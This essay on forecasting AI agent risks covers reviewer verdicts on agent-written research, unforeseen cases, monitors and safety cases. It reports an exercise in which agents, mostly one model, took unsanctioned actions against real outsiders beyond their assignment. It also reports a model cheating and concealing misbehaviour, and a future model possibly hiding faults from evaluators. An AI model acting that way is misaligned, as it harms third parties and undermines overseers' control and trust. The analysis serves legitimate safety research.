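Results also depend on which tasks are averaged. *RSIAgent* uses a later release of the benchmark and only 82 of its tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. It counts one task that failed during set-up as a zero, which is reasonable, but readers need to know about it.

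### Predicting a reviewer's verdict

Research has no list of checkpoints. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised computing hardware. The original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as if it were a conference submission.

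The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and had drawn conclusions that didn't follow. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had many of the same problems.

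Someone could describe the same two runs as successful engineering or as failed research. No program could have checked for a "good answer", because nobody knew beforehand what one would contain. Harding and Sharadin call capabilities like this "benchmark-resistant". Their examples include writing beautiful poetry, making new scientific discoveries, creating new pathogens, persuading people with depression to harm themselves, and organising a particular user's calendar.

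These examples are hard to benchmark for different reasons. Few people can make scientific discoveries, and nobody fully understands how they do it. Readers disagree about which poems are good. A test of whether a model can create a pathogen would have a clear outcome but would be too dangerous to run. The calendar task is too specific for anyone to build a benchmark for it, although the user can easily tell whether the model did it well.

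The calendar suggests a way to make predictions about the others. Instead of defining good research, a forecaster can predict what a stated kind of reviewer will decide. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors to do this. Their median forecast amounts to the following prediction:

> If researchers give a leading agent of June 2026 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer a question from an unpublished conference paper, there is a 30% chance that the paper's authors will rate the result "weak accept" or better.

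An observer can check this without a theory of good research. The two rejections hardly test it, though, because two papers with independent 30% chances of acceptance would both be rejected 49% of the time. The coauthors also gave a median 60% chance that the agents would produce at least some findings of interest to the original authors, and the agents did. But 9 of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Asking for several verdicts on the same work is more informative than asking only whether a reviewer would accept it.

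The prediction has to specify the reviewer because reviewers disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a paper accepted by one committee had only about a 50% chance of being accepted by another. Automated reviewers also gave differing verdicts. One tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, while the agents' own reviewing program never did.

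The original authors know far more about the question than most conference reviewers. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A conference committee would be less likely to have those biases, but its verdict could depend on something trivial. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review, and page length would have determined whether a forecast of acceptance was right.

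Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of being accepted, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. The prediction needs to cover every submission, or a sample that the developer didn't choose.

A verdict is still a substitute for what the reader wants to know. A model might learn to write papers that reviewers accept without getting better at research, so acceptances would rise without an increase in useful findings. The substitution works best when the user cares about the verdict itself, as with the calendar, and less well when the value of the work will become clear only years later.

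### Cases that nobody listed

A prediction can have a clear outcome and still cover only the circumstances its author thought of. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The choice depends on whether the egg is good and on how much the cook minds wasting an egg or washing a saucer.

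Savage called this description a small world. It leaves out almost everything, including who will eat the omelette and whether the cook has turned on the gas. A person who tried to allow for every possibility would have to plan her whole life before breaking the egg. Savage thought people must work with small worlds, but he could not give precise rules for choosing them and said the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

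A small world simplifies in two ways. It groups together possibilities that the cook doesn't need to distinguish, as when "the egg is good" covers both a fresh egg and one that is a week old. This is usually harmless, because a probability can average over details. A small world can also leave out something important entirely, which is a more serious danger.

Forecasters can make any list complete by adding "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony called the equivalent entry in a list of scientific theories the "catch-all" hypothesis. If the listed cases are $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the chance of an incident is

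$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{incident} \mid c_i)\,P(c_i) + P(\text{incident} \mid \text{something else})\,P(\text{something else}).$$

The formula is correct, but its last term is hard to estimate. Suppose the listed cases make up 95% of an agent's use and have an incident rate of 0.1%. If the unlisted cases are equally safe, the overall rate is 0.1%. If instead 10% of them lead to an incident, the overall rate is about 0.6%. The forecaster has to guess the incident rate for cases she can't describe, and that guess may affect the forecast more than all her measurements.

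She could instead restrict the prediction to the listed cases. If something unexpected happened, the prediction would be void, like a cancelled bet, so it would give a customer no guidance about such cases.

A better reply is to use random sampling. If a company tests an agent on jobs drawn at random from its real work, the sample will include odd cases in roughly the proportion in which they occur, and nobody has to list them. Statisticians can also estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. They divide the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of observations, a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a company has 500 reports of agents misbehaving, and 15 kinds of misbehaviour appear only once, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 15/500, or 3%.

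The 3% depends on how finely the company sorts its reports, and it doesn't measure how bad the new kind will be. Like a forecast from replayed conversations, it is least reliable when people start using a more capable model for new kinds of work.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators will keep missing threats because AI systems learn from material that no person could read, and so may develop abilities that no human expert would think to test for. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice a biological threat that people had overlooked. Sampling past work wouldn't reveal such a threat if nobody had yet asked for anything related to it.

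### Counting events that nobody foresaw

People can predict an event whose details they can't imagine if they describe it broadly enough. An insurer, for example, can estimate the risk of a kitchen fire without listing every way one could start. A test that went wrong at AISI in July 2026 shows that this can work for AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, after deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they had caused real-world harm.

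AISI had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, and nobody would have listed these particular actions in advance. But before the exercise, a forecaster could have predicted how many runs would include an action against someone outside the test. The correct figure was 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

That average combines models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%.

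A forecast about a broad class of actions still needs a rule for which actions count. The agents had permission to use the internet, and AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, so someone had to judge which actions were out of scope. A forecaster would need to set that rule beforehand, and it shouldn't depend on what the model believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) re-created the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. An observer can record what an agent did to outsiders without resolving this contradiction.

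In some runs, a mistake in the exercise's instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its assignment. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. The 8% is therefore an average over runs with correct and faulty instructions. It shouldn't be used as a rate for ordinary customers, who have different safeguards, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

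### When early actions change later ones

The 19 actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been distributed at random, about 18 runs would have had at least one. Part of the reason is that Mythos 5 was more prone to these actions than the other models, but its own 17 actions were also clustered. They occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with about 14 expected at random. AISI traces most of the actions to one agent's sustained effort.

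An agent's actions partly determine the situations it faces later. An agent that has started on a forbidden approach gets further chances to misbehave that a more cautious agent never encounters. The average rate of misbehavior per step therefore doesn't determine what will happen during a long run.

Suppose two agents each work for 100 steps. The steady agent has a 1% chance of an unsanctioned action at every step, whatever it has done before. The other agent takes one of two paths at the start. In 90% of runs it accepts the limits of its assignment and never oversteps. In the other 10% it decides to look for a way around them, and then has a 10% chance of an unsanctioned action at every step. The averages per step are identical, but the runs look very different:

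| | Steady agent | Two-path agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsanctioned actions per run | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with at least one | 63% | 10% |
| Average number in those runs | 1.6 | 10 |
| Average per run if a monitor stops the agent after the first | 0.63 | 0.10 |

A company that knew only the 1% figure couldn't tell whether to expect unsanctioned actions in most runs or in one run out of ten, or how much a monitor would help. A monitor that stops the agent after its first unsanctioned action prevents 37% of unsanctioned actions with the steady agent and 90% with the two-path agent.

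The company should also update its forecast based on what it observes early in a run. If the two-path agent has taken 20 steps without overstepping, it is probably on the harmless path, and the chance of an unsanctioned action at the next step has fallen to about 0.13%, compared with a constant 1% for the steady agent.

Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 provides a real example of this dependence. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the record of the most serious run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% is compatible with the much lower 21% of complete runs in which Mythos 5 took any unsanctioned action, because the 83% is conditional on everything that had happened in that run before the restart. The other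 models' results suggest that this history alone was not enough to produce the attack.

Early choices also determined the course of the research experiments. One agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it dropped two after a quick success with the other and stopped exploring after five hours. The second agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper about why they didn't work. Reviews of the drafts kept recommending rejection, but neither agent started over. A forecaster who looked at either project after 14 hours would have had good reason to lower her 30% forecast.

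Dependence between checkpoints can also make success more likely than the average suggests. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would pass them all less than once in ten million attempts. Yet Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Some tasks are easier than others, and an agent that understands a task correctly at the start is likely to pass many of its checkpoints. But none of the models that *OSWorld 2.0* compared by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

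Counting complete runs, as AISI did, again avoids combining rates for separate steps, but it is expensive. Sixty research projects on the scale of those Kirgis and colleagues ran could cost up to $180,000 in model use, and if all sixty failed, evaluators could conclude only that the success rate was probably below 5%.

Even whole runs may not be independent. In AISI's exercise, later agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left on the internet. This makes the interval of 10% to 36% too narrow, because 43 dependent runs provide less information than 43 independent ones. If a company's agents share files or can message each other, the company may have to count them all as a single case, which would leave it with very few cases to estimate from.

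### What the alternatives give up

Predicting a broad class of outcomes keeps the conditional form but loses detail. "An unsanctioned action against an outsider" could mean a minor nuisance or a serious attack, so a forecast that 8% of runs will include one doesn't help a defender decide what to protect. The forecaster can divide the class by severity, but the most severe group will have the fewest cases to base a forecast on. Some classes, such as "something unexpected will happen", are so broad that the prediction is useless.

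Another option is to forecast only a short period and revise the forecast as results come in. Suppose a company starts by estimating that 2% of runs will include an unsanctioned action, and gives this estimate as much weight as 50 observed runs. After a week with no such actions in 100 runs, the estimate falls to 1 in 150, or 0.7%. If 4 of the next 100 runs include one, it returns to 2%. Each forecast covers only a week, so the company doesn't have to foresee a year of changes in its agents' work.

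Short forecasts leave out long-term effects, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to publish a model's files, which nobody can recall after a bad week. A developer who relies on them also has to assume that the company will survive its first bad result and notice it promptly. At AISI, the security team detected the unsanctioned behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. A weekly forecast is useful only if monitoring finds most incidents within the week.

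Lower bounds avoid many of these difficulties. Kirgis and colleagues did not need an agreed standard for good research, or a list of everything that might go wrong, to show that agents can do the engineering for a research project. AISI likewise says only that the behaviour it saw was "possible, sustained, and new". Such a finding holds whether or not the runs were independent, but it does not show how often the behaviour occurs. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safeguards have to cover at least the capabilities a model has demonstrated, but that nobody can be certain how much further they should go.

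A developer can also make a structured argument, often called a safety case, that a system is safe enough to use. The argument can draw on evidence that can't be expressed as a rate, such as limits on what the agent can access and the skill of the people monitoring it. According to Barnett and Thiergart, these arguments often assume that a model which doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm, and that weaker warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does. They doubt both assumptions because testers may fail to bring out a capability, and the warning signs could appear at the same time as the danger or not at all.

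METR makes a more modest argument of this type about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI found incidents in its own use of the model and told METR about them. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR also says a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. The incident rate alone would suggest that the future model was safer.

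But it is hard to say what would prove such an argument wrong. If the next model misbehaves openly, METR can say that detection still works. If the model doesn't, it may be better behaved or better at hiding its misbehavior. Outsiders also have to trust whoever makes the argument. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

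A written argument can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because its text stays the same when a premise stops being true. AISI had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. If it had assigned a probability to the premise that agents would leave outsiders alone, and checked it against each new model's first few runs, it might have noticed the problem sooner.
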